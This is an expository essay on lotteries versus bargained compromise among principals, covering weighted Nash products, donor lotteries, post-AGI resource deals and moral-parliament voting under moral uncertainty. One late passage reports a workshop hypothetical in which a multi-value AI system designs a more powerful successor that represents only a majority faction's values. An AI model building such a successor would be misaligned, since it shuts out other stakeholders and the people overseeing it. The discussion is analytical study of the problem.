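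The same inequality shows that the weighted Nash product selects C. Starting from C, the sum is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for P's favourite, 0.3/0.6 = 0.50 for Q's and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 for R's. All three are below 1, so giving any of these policies some probability would lower the product. P would prefer a lottery with a small chance of its own favourite and C otherwise, but this rule selects C with certainty.

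A version of the guarantee holds for groups. *Fair mixing* (2017) considers voters with equal weights who either like or dislike each option. If 30% of the voters like the same option, then under the Nash product their average chance of getting an outcome they like is at least 30%.

### When a rival's favourite has some value

The draw is worth a principal's weight times its maximum only if that principal gets nothing when someone else wins. If Q's favourite were worth 0.8 to P instead of 0, the draw would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74 to P, and P would turn down C.

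In such cases, the Nash product can leave someone worse off than the draw would. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, recommend the product as a rule for donors who pool their money, weighting each donor by their contribution. In one of their examples, two donors contribute one unit each. Every unit spent on project A is worth 1 to each donor, and every unit spent on project B is worth 3 to the second donor and nothing to the first.

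Under the rule, 1.5 goes to A and 0.5 to B, which gives the second donor 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. That is half of the 6 she would get if B received everything, so the guarantee holds. But if the donors tossed a coin for control of the pool, she would get 6 if she won and 2 if she lost, an average of 4. In a similar counterexample by de Clippel, one player gains even when the other dictates the result.

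The remedy is to make the draw the disagreement point. The rule then multiplies each person's gain over the draw and excludes any result that leaves someone worse off than under the draw. For the two donors, no way of spending the money is better for both than the coin toss, so the rule gives them the same expected utilities as the toss. Spending one unit on each project would give them those utilities with certainty.

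The starting point also affects how the parties share a gain. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists get 100 − *a*²/100 when the welfarists get *a*. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the draw gives the welfarists 20 and the ecologists 80. Tomasik chooses the compromise with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the draw, which gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Maximizing the weighted product measured from 0 gives almost the same answer, 33 and 89. The difference is larger at even odds. Measuring from the draw gives the welfarists 61 and the ecologists 63, while measuring from 0 gives them 58 and 67.

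### Deals made before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals in an open contest also face a lottery, even if they never agreed to one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China both expect advanced AI to give one of them a decisive advantage, and agree that each has a 50% chance. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, on which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Both countries would therefore prefer an even split, which would give each of them 5,000 units.

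The size of this gain depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility, under which each power values the gamble at 100 units, leaving a surplus of 9,800 of the 10,000 units. With square-root utility, each power would value the gamble at about 2,550 units, and the surplus would be about 4,900. Both powers would still prefer an even split to the contest.

The surplus also shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win.

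| Leading power's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal, in units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both powers would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. A power with a 99% chance would demand about 91% of the resources.

Suppose the two powers start at even odds and wait for news that will put one of them at 90%. The surplus then falls from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever power gains. More generally, Forethought shows that, under its assumptions, the expected surplus never grows with time if both powers share the same estimate of the odds and revise it rationally. The power that is ahead may still want to wait for a stronger position, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share of today's surplus to settle early.

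Parties can also insure each other when they don't know how much there will be to share. In another of Forethought's examples, two people are equally likely to have 100 units each or 10 units each. One has linear utility, and the other, who is more cautious, has logarithmic utility. The cautious one promises to give the other 30 units if they have 100 each, in return for 8 units if they have 10 each. This raises the other's expected holdings from 55 to 66 units, and raises the guaranteed amount that the cautious one would consider equally good from 31.6 to 35.5 units.

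Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the book's discussion of collaboration, includes the advice to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. But at that stage people don't yet recognise the project as important. Bostrom suggested people could meanwhile promote a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The summary also includes a warning not to rely too much on concave utility, because people's returns to wealth may diminish less in future, for example if money can buy them more time to enjoy it.

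Early deals require people to commit before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with extreme wealth. One safeguard would be to cap what anyone can commit, for instance at 10% of their claim on future resources, but a cap would also limit the gains. Forethought considers deals between great powers the most promising kind and the hardest to achieve, partly because a power that pulled ahead could break its promise.

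### Finding the compromise

Even if an option is better than the draw for everyone, negotiators may not find it or agree to it. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control or abortion debates should cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause that both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this, and suggests that each side may overestimate how much its money achieves, or that some donors care more about showing their allegiance than about changing policy. When people regard a value as sacred, offering them money to give it up can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

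Overconfidence can prevent a deal even when both sides understand the terms. If the ecologists and the welfarists each believe they have a 70% chance of winning the race, both will reject a compromise worth 60. A weighted draw removes this obstacle because everyone knows the chances.

Negotiators may also lack information. Italian taxpayers can each direct 0.5% of their income tax to one organisation of their choice, and more than 10 million did so in 2017. Brandl and colleagues suggest that most of them would probably be happy to support any of several organisations, and that an organiser who knew which ones could probably find an allocation that every participant preferred.

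If principals do report all their utilities, a simple procedure leads to the weighted Nash compromise. Each principal controls a share of the probability equal to its weight. In each round, it divides that share among the options in proportion to how much each option contributed to its expected utility in the previous round. If P, Q and R start by giving each of the four policies a 25% chance, C's chance rises to 39% after one round and 54% after two, and eventually approaches 100%.

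But the principals may have a reason to lie. If P claimed that C was worth only 0.4 to it, the weighted Nash product would give P's favourite a one-in-six chance and C the rest. P's true expected utility would rise from 0.7 to 0.75, while Q's and R's would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

How people negotiate also matters. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) studies a process in which pairs of people bargain in turn, and each pair's result becomes the fallback for the next. On *median graphs*, a family of option spaces that includes lines and grids, the group's expected total loss is never higher than under random dictatorship. If everyone bargains in a single round instead, the result can be the same as random dictatorship. In a large group, coordination is also harder, and any member may hold out for better terms.

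P, Q and R would still risk little by negotiating if they first agreed to fall back on the weighted draw. If they never found C, they would lose only the time and effort of looking for it.

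## Which value systems would rather take the lottery?

If P, Q and R have square-root values, they would together accept 38% of the computing power instead of a lottery for all of it. Principals with other values would ask for more. The table gives the smallest certain share that each would accept instead of its 50%, 30% or 20% chance of everything.

| Value of a share *x* | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
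| Square root (√*x*) | 25% | 9% | 4% | 38% |
| Linear (*x*) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Quadratic (*x*²) | 71% | 55% | 45% | about 170% |
| All or nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |

If the total is below 100%, the principals have a surplus to divide. If it is exactly 100%, a division can match the draw but can't make everyone better off. If it is above 100%, every division leaves at least one principal worse off than the draw would.

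### Linear and convex values

A principal with linear values is indifferent between half of the computing power and an even chance of all of it, so its choice depends on other considerations. It might choose a lottery to avoid the trouble of negotiating, or accept a division because a rival with concave values offers it a share slightly larger than its weight.

Principals with convex values prefer the lottery to a compromise. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build a happy brain and believes that the brain's value grows with the square of its size. If the agent had all the matter in reach, *M*, the brain would be worth *M*². A guaranteed half of the matter would give a brain worth *M*²/4, whereas an even chance of getting all of it has an expected value of *M*²/2, which is twice as much. If two such agents wanted different kinds of brain, both would rather toss a coin for all the matter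 than split it.

Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* that the same holds for any number of principals with convex values. Replacing each principal's share of a fixed supply with the same percentage chance of getting all of it doesn't change the amount each expects on average. But each now gets everything or nothing, and convex utility makes that spread valuable. If P, Q and R had quadratic values, shares equal to their weights would be worth 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 to them, and the lottery would be worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lauzier and colleagues also showed that when all principals have convex values, no other allocation would make one better off than under the lottery without making another worse off.

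Their result concerns a single resource that each principal uses for its own ends. With several resources, even strongly convex principals may do better without a lottery. In *Beyond Cake Cutting*, Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022) point out that giving each party all of its favourite resource can be better for everyone than a lottery over the entire bundle. Suppose one of two equal principals values all the computers at 0.8 and all the land at 0.2, while the other has the opposite values. A coin toss for the entire bundle is worth 0.5 to each. If the first takes the computers and the second takes the land, each gets 0.8.

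### Thresholds and sacred values

Some goals yield nothing without a minimum amount of a resource. Caragiannis and colleagues give the example of shares in a company, whose value to an owner may jump once she holds more than half. In the extreme case, where anything less than the whole is worthless, dividing the resource destroys its value.

A threshold doesn't always lead to a lottery. If P needs 60% of the computing power and Q needs 40%, both can have what they need. If both need 60%, one of them must go without, and drawing lots is the only way to give each a chance.

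Sacred values can also create all-or-nothing preferences. Suppose a religious community regards any building on a holy site as desecration. Leaving 90% of the site untouched might then be worth nothing to it. If the community ranks avoiding desecration above everything else, it will choose whatever makes desecration least likely, so it would prefer a 10% chance of full control to a compromise that definitely allows one small building.

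Yet the same community could accept a compromise that put the building somewhere else. Two communities with different holy sites may not need to draw lots, since each can keep its own. Tomasik's examples of disputes over sacred values include abortion and holy lands, where the parties may find no such alternative. Even then, people who are offended by an offer of money for a sacred value may be just as unwilling to stake it on a lottery.

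### Donor lotteries

Someone with linear values can still have a good reason to prefer a lottery if using the resource involves a fixed cost. Hoffman's *Claim explainer* (2016) discusses *donor lotteries*, in which people pool the money they plan to give to charity and randomly draw one contributor to decide where all of it goes. Each person's chance of being drawn is proportional to their contribution. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano had recently set one up for members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

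Suppose a donor has $5,000 and needs five hours of research to choose a charity. She expects the best charity she finds to add a healthy year to someone's life for every $250, so her money would buy 20 years. If she instead takes a 10% chance of directing $50,000, she still expects to buy 20 years, because winning would let her buy 200. But she needs to do the research only if she wins, so her expected research time falls from five hours to half an hour.

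She could also use a win to choose more carefully. If she could find a charity that was 10% more effective with ten hours of research, her expected result would rise to 22 years, for an expected hour of work. The case for a lottery is stronger still if she knows of a promising new programme that can't start with less than $50,000, because her $5,000 would achieve nothing there.

The same reasoning applies to P, Q and R. Suppose each has linear values but must use 10% of the total computing power to set up its policy before it gets any benefit. If they divide the computing power by weight, they have 40%, 20% and 10% left after set-up. If they draw lots, only the winner has to set up its policy, and the expected amounts left are 45%, 27% and 18%. R gains most, because set-up would have used half of its share.

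The advantage disappears if the principals can share the set-up. They could spend the 10% once and divide the remaining 90% by weight, which would guarantee them the same 45%, 27% and 18%. *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* makes a similar objection about charity. It accepts that larger donations bring economies of scale, but recommends EA Funds, which pools donations, as a better and more easily understood way to achieve them.

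A pooled fund works best for donors who trust the same people to spend their money. Hoffman compares deferring to GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, to entering a donor lottery whose founders "declared themselves the winners in advance". Donors do less research, but find it hard to check that the founders share their values. Entrants in an actual lottery don't need to share values. Hoffman advises donors to enter only if they would do so even when every other entrant planned to buy a sports car with the money. The good that other winners might do isn't a reason to enter, because they would have given their money anyway.

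Not every donor benefits from a lottery. One charity writer replied to Hoffman that she would do the research anyway for her articles, and that her own donations showed readers she believed what she wrote. A donor also has reason to avoid the lottery if her first few thousand dollars do more good than later ones, for instance because a small gift can start a useful relationship with a charity.

### One use of resources for two sets of values

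Convex values are a reason not to divide a resource, but two principals with such values might still use all of it in a way that serves both. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good" in *Convergence and Compromise* and gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. If each group valued this society at 0.9 of its ideal, both would prefer it to a coin toss, even if their values were quadratic, because neither would have to accept less of the resource.

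If principals have equal weights and get nothing from each other's favourites, two of them will prefer a hybrid to the lottery only if each finds it worth more than half of her ideal. With a thousand principals, it need only be worth more than a thousandth. This is why the million galaxy owners could all gain from funding a good they shared. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that such a deal needs at least 1/*m* people, where a unit spent on the shared good is worth *m* times as much to each person as a unit spent on her own favourite. Forethought considers values of *m* from one down to one millionth quite plausible, which would mean groups of up to a million people.

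Other deals work because some principals are easy to satisfy. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought imagines that most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group believes in total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the largest sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a society that met its ideals, and the utilitarians could use all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get very close to the best future they could imagine, even if one were much smaller than the other.

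The majority's chance of winning the lottery determines how much a compromise must offer it. A majority with a 99% chance of winning all the galaxies would accept the Milky Way alone only if it valued that at least 99% as much as having them all. That is plausible if it cares very little about what happens elsewhere. If its values were linear in the number of galaxies, it would refuse, because the Milky Way is one of billions.

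Forethought therefore expects much smaller gains from trade between views that are linear and weigh future benefits the same as present ones. People with such views are *resource-insatiable*, meaning they always gain from more resources and never come close to being satisfied. Each view probably has its own highly specific best use for matter and energy, so a compromise between two of these uses would score poorly on both views. Similar views may be even harder to reconcile. Forethought's example is Annie and Bob, who both value worship but disagree about which deity to worship. No single act of worship serves both, and they want the same resources. Either of them could probably trade more profitably with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

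*The value of moral diversity* shows how these differences might play out if people bought and sold the resources of space. It describes three groups:

- "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings
- "rivals", whose values are also linear but need the same resources for something else, such as copies of themselves or space that nobody touches
- "easygoers", who care about the Milky Way but not much about anything further away.

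In an auction, the easygoers push up prices nearby and leave the distant galaxies cheap. The bodhisattvas and rivals then divide those galaxies. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals of equal wealth, the bodhisattvas get a share of *B*/(*B* + *R*). If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 of a large population, each group can expect about half of the distant resources, because the easygoers take almost none.

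The auction brings large gains over a draw among the whole population, in which a bodhisattva would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. But once only bodhisattvas and rivals remain, there is little left to gain. If the two groups are equal in size, a coin toss for all the distant galaxies is worth as much to each group as being guaranteed half of them.

Linear principals can still trade with each other if they differ about something else, for example if one prefers resources near home or wants them sooner. They can also insure more cautious principals, as in the earlier example of two people who don't know whether they will have 100 units each or 10. The linear person gives up some units if they have 10 each, in return for more if they have 100 each.

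*Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a stranger version of this bargain. A total utilitarian who learns she is in a universe with limited resources might reason that she should have traded away her influence there for more influence in much larger universes, and should now act as if she had. According to the post, she may reject this argument. An actual contract would avoid the problem if both sides signed it before learning how many resources were available.

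### Deals that contain a draw

Real groups may include principals with different kinds of utility. Suppose two principals have equal chances of winning the whole resource in a draw, and one has square-root utility. It will accept a guaranteed 25% of the resource instead, since √0.25 = 0.5, which equals its expected utility from the draw. The other principal gets the remaining 75%. If its utility is linear, that share is worth 0.75 to it, compared with 0.5 from the draw. If its utility is quadratic, the share is worth 0.75² = 0.56, which is still more than 0.5. So one cautious principal can be enough to make a guaranteed division better than the draw, even when the other likes risk.

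They can do better still by putting a different lottery into the deal:

| Arrangement | Square-root principal | Quadratic principal |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certain shares of 25% and 75% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 75% chance of shares of 1/9 and 8/9; 25% chance that the square-root principal gets everything | 0.50 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the square-root principal expects 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, and the quadratic one expects 0.75 × (8/9)² = 0.59. The quadratic principal accepts a one-in-four chance of getting nothing because it gets a much larger share the rest of the time. Caragiannis and colleagues found the same pattern in another pair of principals, one with concave utility and one with convex, where an all-or-nothing coin toss was worse for both than some other lotteries in which neither would envy the other's prospects.

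Suppose there are three principals with equal weights, one with square-root utility and two with quadratic utility. A lottery for the whole resource gives each an expected utility of one third. Instead, they can give the square-root principal one ninth of the resource for certain, which is also worth a third to it. The other two then toss a coin for the remaining eight ninths, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5 × (8/9)² = 0.395 instead of 0.333. If they divided the eight ninths equally, each would get only (4/9)² = 0.198.

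The certain ninth is a *guaranteed floor*, the minimum a principal receives whatever the draw. With a floor of one eighth, all three would gain. The square-root principal would get 0.354, and the quadratic ones would each expect 0.383.

Lauzier and colleagues proved more generally that, in any efficient deal for a group like this, at most one principal with convex utility ends up with any of the resource, and the holdings of principals with concave utility never move in opposite directions. The theorem doesn't determine how much each type gets. The concave principals may stay out of the gambling, or they may gamble as a group against the convex ones, as the square-root principal does in the last row of the table.

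Similar deals are possible when value systems have thresholds. Suppose P and Q each need 60% of the computing power to achieve anything, while R has linear values. R could take 40% for certain, which is better than its 20% chance of everything in the original lottery. P and Q could then draw for the other 60%, with odds of 5 to 3 to match their weights. This would raise P's chance of success from 50% to 62.5% and Q's from 30% to 37.5%.

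### How rare are such values?

Tomasik thinks that agents with quadratic values are rare, but he warns against ignoring the possibility. Evidence on human attitudes to risk is more mixed. Lauzier and colleagues report that most people avoid risk when they have a moderate or high chance of a gain, but tend to seek it when they face losses or have a small chance of a large gain. They cite an experiment by Grimm and colleagues in which participants preferred to share risks when gains were at stake but to gamble when losses were.

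This could matter for negotiations, because the same compromise can look like a gain or a loss. C gives P 0.2 more than the draw, but it is also a certain loss of 0.3 compared with P's favourite policy. People who compare C with their favourite policy might choose the draw even though C is better for them by their own considered judgement.

People also tend to overweight small chances, which makes lotteries more attractive. Under a standard formula for how people weigh probabilities, they treat a 10% chance as if it were about 17%. Ten people with equal claims to a modest sum would therefore all rather draw for the whole sum than take a tenth each. Lauzier and colleagues found that this preference reverses when the sum is large enough and the value of extra money falls off steeply, for example logarithmically. Even then, their model implies that people would want a small lottery on top of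 a sure share. Ten people who had divided a fortune equally would each put a dollar into a draw for all ten dollars.

These findings describe how people choose, which may differ from what they value. Economists usually treat expected utility as the standard for rational choice, and someone who treats a 10% chance as if it were 17% violates it. She might regret preferring the lottery once she thought about it, whereas Tomasik's agent would not.

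### Wealth and reflection

Most people today don't care much about distant galaxies, and they value extra resources less as they get more. Forethought suggests this might change if people adopt linear views after long reflection with the help of very advanced AI, if technology lets them benefit personally from vast resources, or if they become so rich that their other wants are satisfied.

A simple example shows the effect of wealth. Suppose a person values *x* units spent on her own comfort at 2√*x*, and *y* units spent on a cause at *y*/10. She spends her first 100 units on comfort, because each adds more value there than it would if spent on the cause, and spends the rest on the cause. Suppose she and another person with the same tastes but a different cause must either divide a fortune equally or toss a coin for it.

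| Total to share | Value of a certain half | Value of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 14.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 units | 50,010 | 50,005 |

Dividing is worth 41% more to each of them than the toss when there are 100 units, but only 0.01% more when there are a million. They could keep even that small gain by guaranteeing each person 100 units and tossing a coin for the rest.

Great wealth could therefore make people nearly indifferent between dividing resources and drawing lots for them, without making them generous. Forethought lists several selfish wants that might never run out. People might want more years of bliss, more copies of themselves, or galaxies to own as collector's items. Some might want larger works of art than their rivals have, in which case one person's gain is another's loss. Today's billionaires have a combined wealth of about $16 trillion, which might earn $800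 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion a year. Forethought makes a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then so is about one in 100 of those with linear preferences.

Saving could shift wealth in the same direction. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present have more reason to invest than to spend, so they may end up with a larger share of wealth. This would take a long time, and Forethought notes that people might make the most important decisions before it had much effect.

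Wealth also removes one reason for drawing lots. The donor with $5,000 gains from a lottery because research takes so much of her time relative to her gift. A foundation with billions can afford the research and pay for a whole programme by itself. Linear values alone would leave it indifferent to a fair draw. It would want one only if it had convex values or a project too large even for its own budget.

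The timing of a deal may matter more than the eventual mix of values. Forethought says that people who bargain while they are still fairly poor might get most of what they want from a small share of the total. Once they are very rich, any further wants would be linear in resources, and other people could no longer satisfy them with such a small share.

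## How does proportional chances voting deal with moral uncertainty?

One person can face the same problem as P, Q and R. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in each case, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. This is *moral uncertainty*, doubt about what is right that would remain even if she knew all the relevant facts. The rival moral theories take the place of the principals, and her credences in them are the weights. According to *Accounting for Context* (2026), AI researchers have also used methods for moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups in society, treating the share of people who endorse each theory as the credence in it.

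### From a sketch to a voting rule

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Suppose someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most questions in return for concessions on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

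Newberry and Ord turned this sketch into a more definite procedure:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, for example one for each percentage point.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion.
4. A draw decides, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

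Newberry and Ord distinguish this procedure from random dictatorship by the bargaining in its second step. Voters under random dictatorship could also talk beforehand, so the practical difference is whether the delegates can make deals and rely on each other to keep them.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example in which ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it but drowns the others, while leaving both open saves some of each. The person choosing has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which all these animals' lives count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's.

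| | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts open | 16 | 8 |
| Even draw between the two rescues | 15 | 7.5 |

Both sets of delegates would do better by agreeing to leave the shafts open than by voting for their favourites. But if Singer's delegates broke the agreement and voted for the canaries, they would expect 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 16 = 18 instead of 16. Kagan's delegates could likewise gain by voting for the giraffes. If both sides broke the agreement, the result would again be the even draw. As under random dictatorship, a voter acting alone always does best by voting for her favourite.

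### Kira's Dinner

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four theories. Human Welfare counts only human wellbeing, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, Animal Welfare counts all animals, and No Pork forbids eating pork.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
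|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

The first three theories permit only the best option, so an option is wrong whether it is slightly or much worse than the best. Under Human Welfare, for example, the curry is wrong only because Kira would enjoy the pie more.

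Human Welfare's 40 delegates favour the pie, which the other 60 consider a serious wrong. In a majority vote the 60 could unite and defeat it, but in a proportional draw Human Welfare's votes would give it a 40% chance of winning however the others voted. The only way to remove that risk is to persuade Human Welfare's delegates to vote for something else.

Animal Welfare's ten delegates also fear the linguine, which could get up to 50 votes. No Pork's delegates lose nothing by voting for the curry instead, and Vertebrate Welfare's delegates lose only some of Kira's enjoyment. Nobody objects strongly to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose it.

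Human Welfare's delegates will agree to the curry only if they get something in return on another motion. The curry is the worst of the three meals for them, so if they cared only about this dinner, they would prefer any draw that gave another meal a chance.

Suppose the parliament is also choosing Kira's next job, and Human Welfare's delegates care 50 times as much about that as about having the pie instead of the curry. If having the pie instead of the curry is worth 1 to them, giving up a 40% chance of the pie loses them 0.4. Five extra votes on the job would raise their chance of getting their way by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. They would gladly make that trade, and the other delegates might be willing to give up five votes to avoid the pork.

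If dinner were the only decision, the linguine might be the more likely compromise. If Human Welfare's delegates value the pie at 1 and the curry at 0, a draw with 40 votes for the pie and 60 for the curry is worth 0.4 to them. If they value the linguine at more than about 0.44, they would do better by joining Vertebrate Welfare's and No Pork's delegates in voting for it, even if Animal Welfare's ten still voted for the curry. The verdict for the curry therefore depends partly on which other decisions the delegates can trade.

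### Other ways to choose the meal

| Method | Kira's meal |
|---|---|
| Follow the favourite theory | Pork pie |
| Follow the favourite option | Linguine with clams |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Probably lentil curry |
| Moral parliament | Probably lentil curry |

*Following the favourite theory* means acting on the theory with the highest credence, which here is Human Welfare. The result can depend on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose someone has 9% credence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then their favourite theory, even if all ten versions of utilitarianism recommend the same action. In a parliament, the 90 utilitarian delegates would vote for that action, however many versions they represented.

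*Following the favourite option* avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Here that is the linguine, with a 50% chance, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. But this method ignores how much is at stake, so Human Welfare's mild preference for the pie counts as much as an absolute ban.

*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. To maximize its expected value, Kira would multiply each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default method. Suppose she has ruled out the pie, and the three welfare theories measure her enjoyment on the same scale. The curry then beats the linguine if, according to Animal Welfare, the harm to the clams is more than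 eight times the enjoyment she would give up. The threshold is eight because she has a total of 80% credence in the three theories on which her enjoyment matters, and 10% in the one on which the clams matter.

This method accounts for the stakes, but it requires a common scale for comparing theories, which may not exist. It can also lead to *fanaticism*, in which a theory with a tiny credence controls the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person. In a parliament, such a theory gets no extra delegates for its high stakes.

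Newberry and Ord also argue that maximizing expected choiceworthiness tends to favour extreme options. In the mine example, if a giraffe's life has the same value on both views, the expected value is 12.5 for saving the canaries and 12 for leaving both shafts open, so the method rejects the compromise. But if each view's scale runs from 0 for the rescue it likes less to 1 for the one it prefers, leaving both shafts open is worth 0.6 on each view. The method then chooses it whenever both credences are between 40% and 60%, which are also the credences at which both sets of delegates would prefer it to the draw. With suitable scales, then, the parliament favours compromise no more than maximizing expected choiceworthiness does. Its advantage here is that it doesn't need a common scale.

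### A lottery that never takes place

A real draw can still choose an option that almost every delegate rejects. In Bostrom's sketch, which Newberry and Ord follow on this point, the delegates bargain and vote as if a proportional draw will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This is meant to preserve the incentive to compromise without the risk of a bad draw. Newberry and Ord say that because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they never find out there is no draw.

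The pretence can itself cause problems when bargaining is incomplete. Suppose No Pork's delegates have agreed to vote for the curry, but Vertebrate Welfare's have not. The count is 40 for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry. Delegates who believe the draw is real needn't worry about splitting the vote against pork, because the pie's chance would be 40% either way. Yet the pie wins outright, although 60 delegates consider it a serious wrong.

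With only two options and no other motion to trade votes on, the larger side always wins. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal, one participant imagines a choice between A and B. The slightly more probable theory ranks A a little higher, while the other theory ranks it far lower. If the credences were 51% and 49%, a real draw would give B a 49% chance, but B has no chance when the draw is only pretended. Another participant suggested adding dummy motions, so that the second theory's delegates could trade away votes that will never matter.

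Real parties would probably discover the pretence. If the leading option got 60% of the votes each time, a real draw would pick it ten times in a row with a probability of only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The parties could also ask to watch the draw. Newberry and Ord accept that members of an actual parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. Once P knew that plurality decided, it would have no reason to accept C. The draw has to be real to keep such parties' incentive to compromise, so they must accept that it will sometimes choose badly.

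The same online discussion includes a harder case involving AI. Participants in two workshops had considered an AI system that combines several value systems and is designing a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represented only their own values, and the participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. One reply was that delegates who believed a random draw would decide the vote would have reason to agree in advance never to support such a plan. But some might refuse if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first. Actually holding the draw would not remove the danger, because a group with 10% of the votes would have a 10% chance of excluding everyone else.

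### Cycles and separate decisions

If the option with the most votes wins, the parliament can also give inconsistent verdicts. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks A above B above C, the second B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. In separate choices between two options, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Someone who started with A could therefore swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, with a majority in favour each time.

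Newberry and Ord call these cycles a major theoretical defect, but argue that avoiding fanaticism almost requires them. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any method for dealing with uncertainty about facts must either let tiny chances of huge gains dominate, be too timid about taking risks for huge gains, or allow such cycles.

Separate votes can also produce a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than another available series. Suppose three theories with equal credence face three proposals. Each proposal has a value of 1 on two of the theories and −5 on the third, which is a different theory each time. All three proposals pass by two votes to one, so their total value on each theory is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Rejecting all three would have a total value of 0 on each theory. Separate proportional draws would be little better than the votes, with an expected total of −2 on each theory.

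If the delegates considered the proposals together, they could agree to reject them all. Taken to its limit, this approach would require one decision covering a person's entire life, and even 30 yes-or-no choices allow more than a billion combinations. Newberry and Ord instead recommend using the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This is practical, but the person could still make a sequence of choices that every theory rejects.

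### What may the delegates do to each other?

Newberry and Ord don't specify how the delegates reach a deal or what happens if someone breaks it. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail, but had no full definition of it and no rule for setting the agenda. Proportional chances voting makes threats more powerful, because even one vote affects the odds. In the earlier example, one principal values option E at 1 and 99 others value it at −1,000. Moving that principal's vote from E to X would raise each of the others' expected utility by about 10. They would have good reason to offer that principal something in return, even if the principal was only pretending to want E. Under plurality voting, they could ignore the threat.

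The choice of procedure strongly affects the result. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* simulates how such parliaments would divide a charitable budget. In one test, its developers used a survey of effective altruists to set the number of delegates for each moral view. Following the favourite theory favoured work on global catastrophic risks, while ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and Nash bargaining spread the money over several causes.

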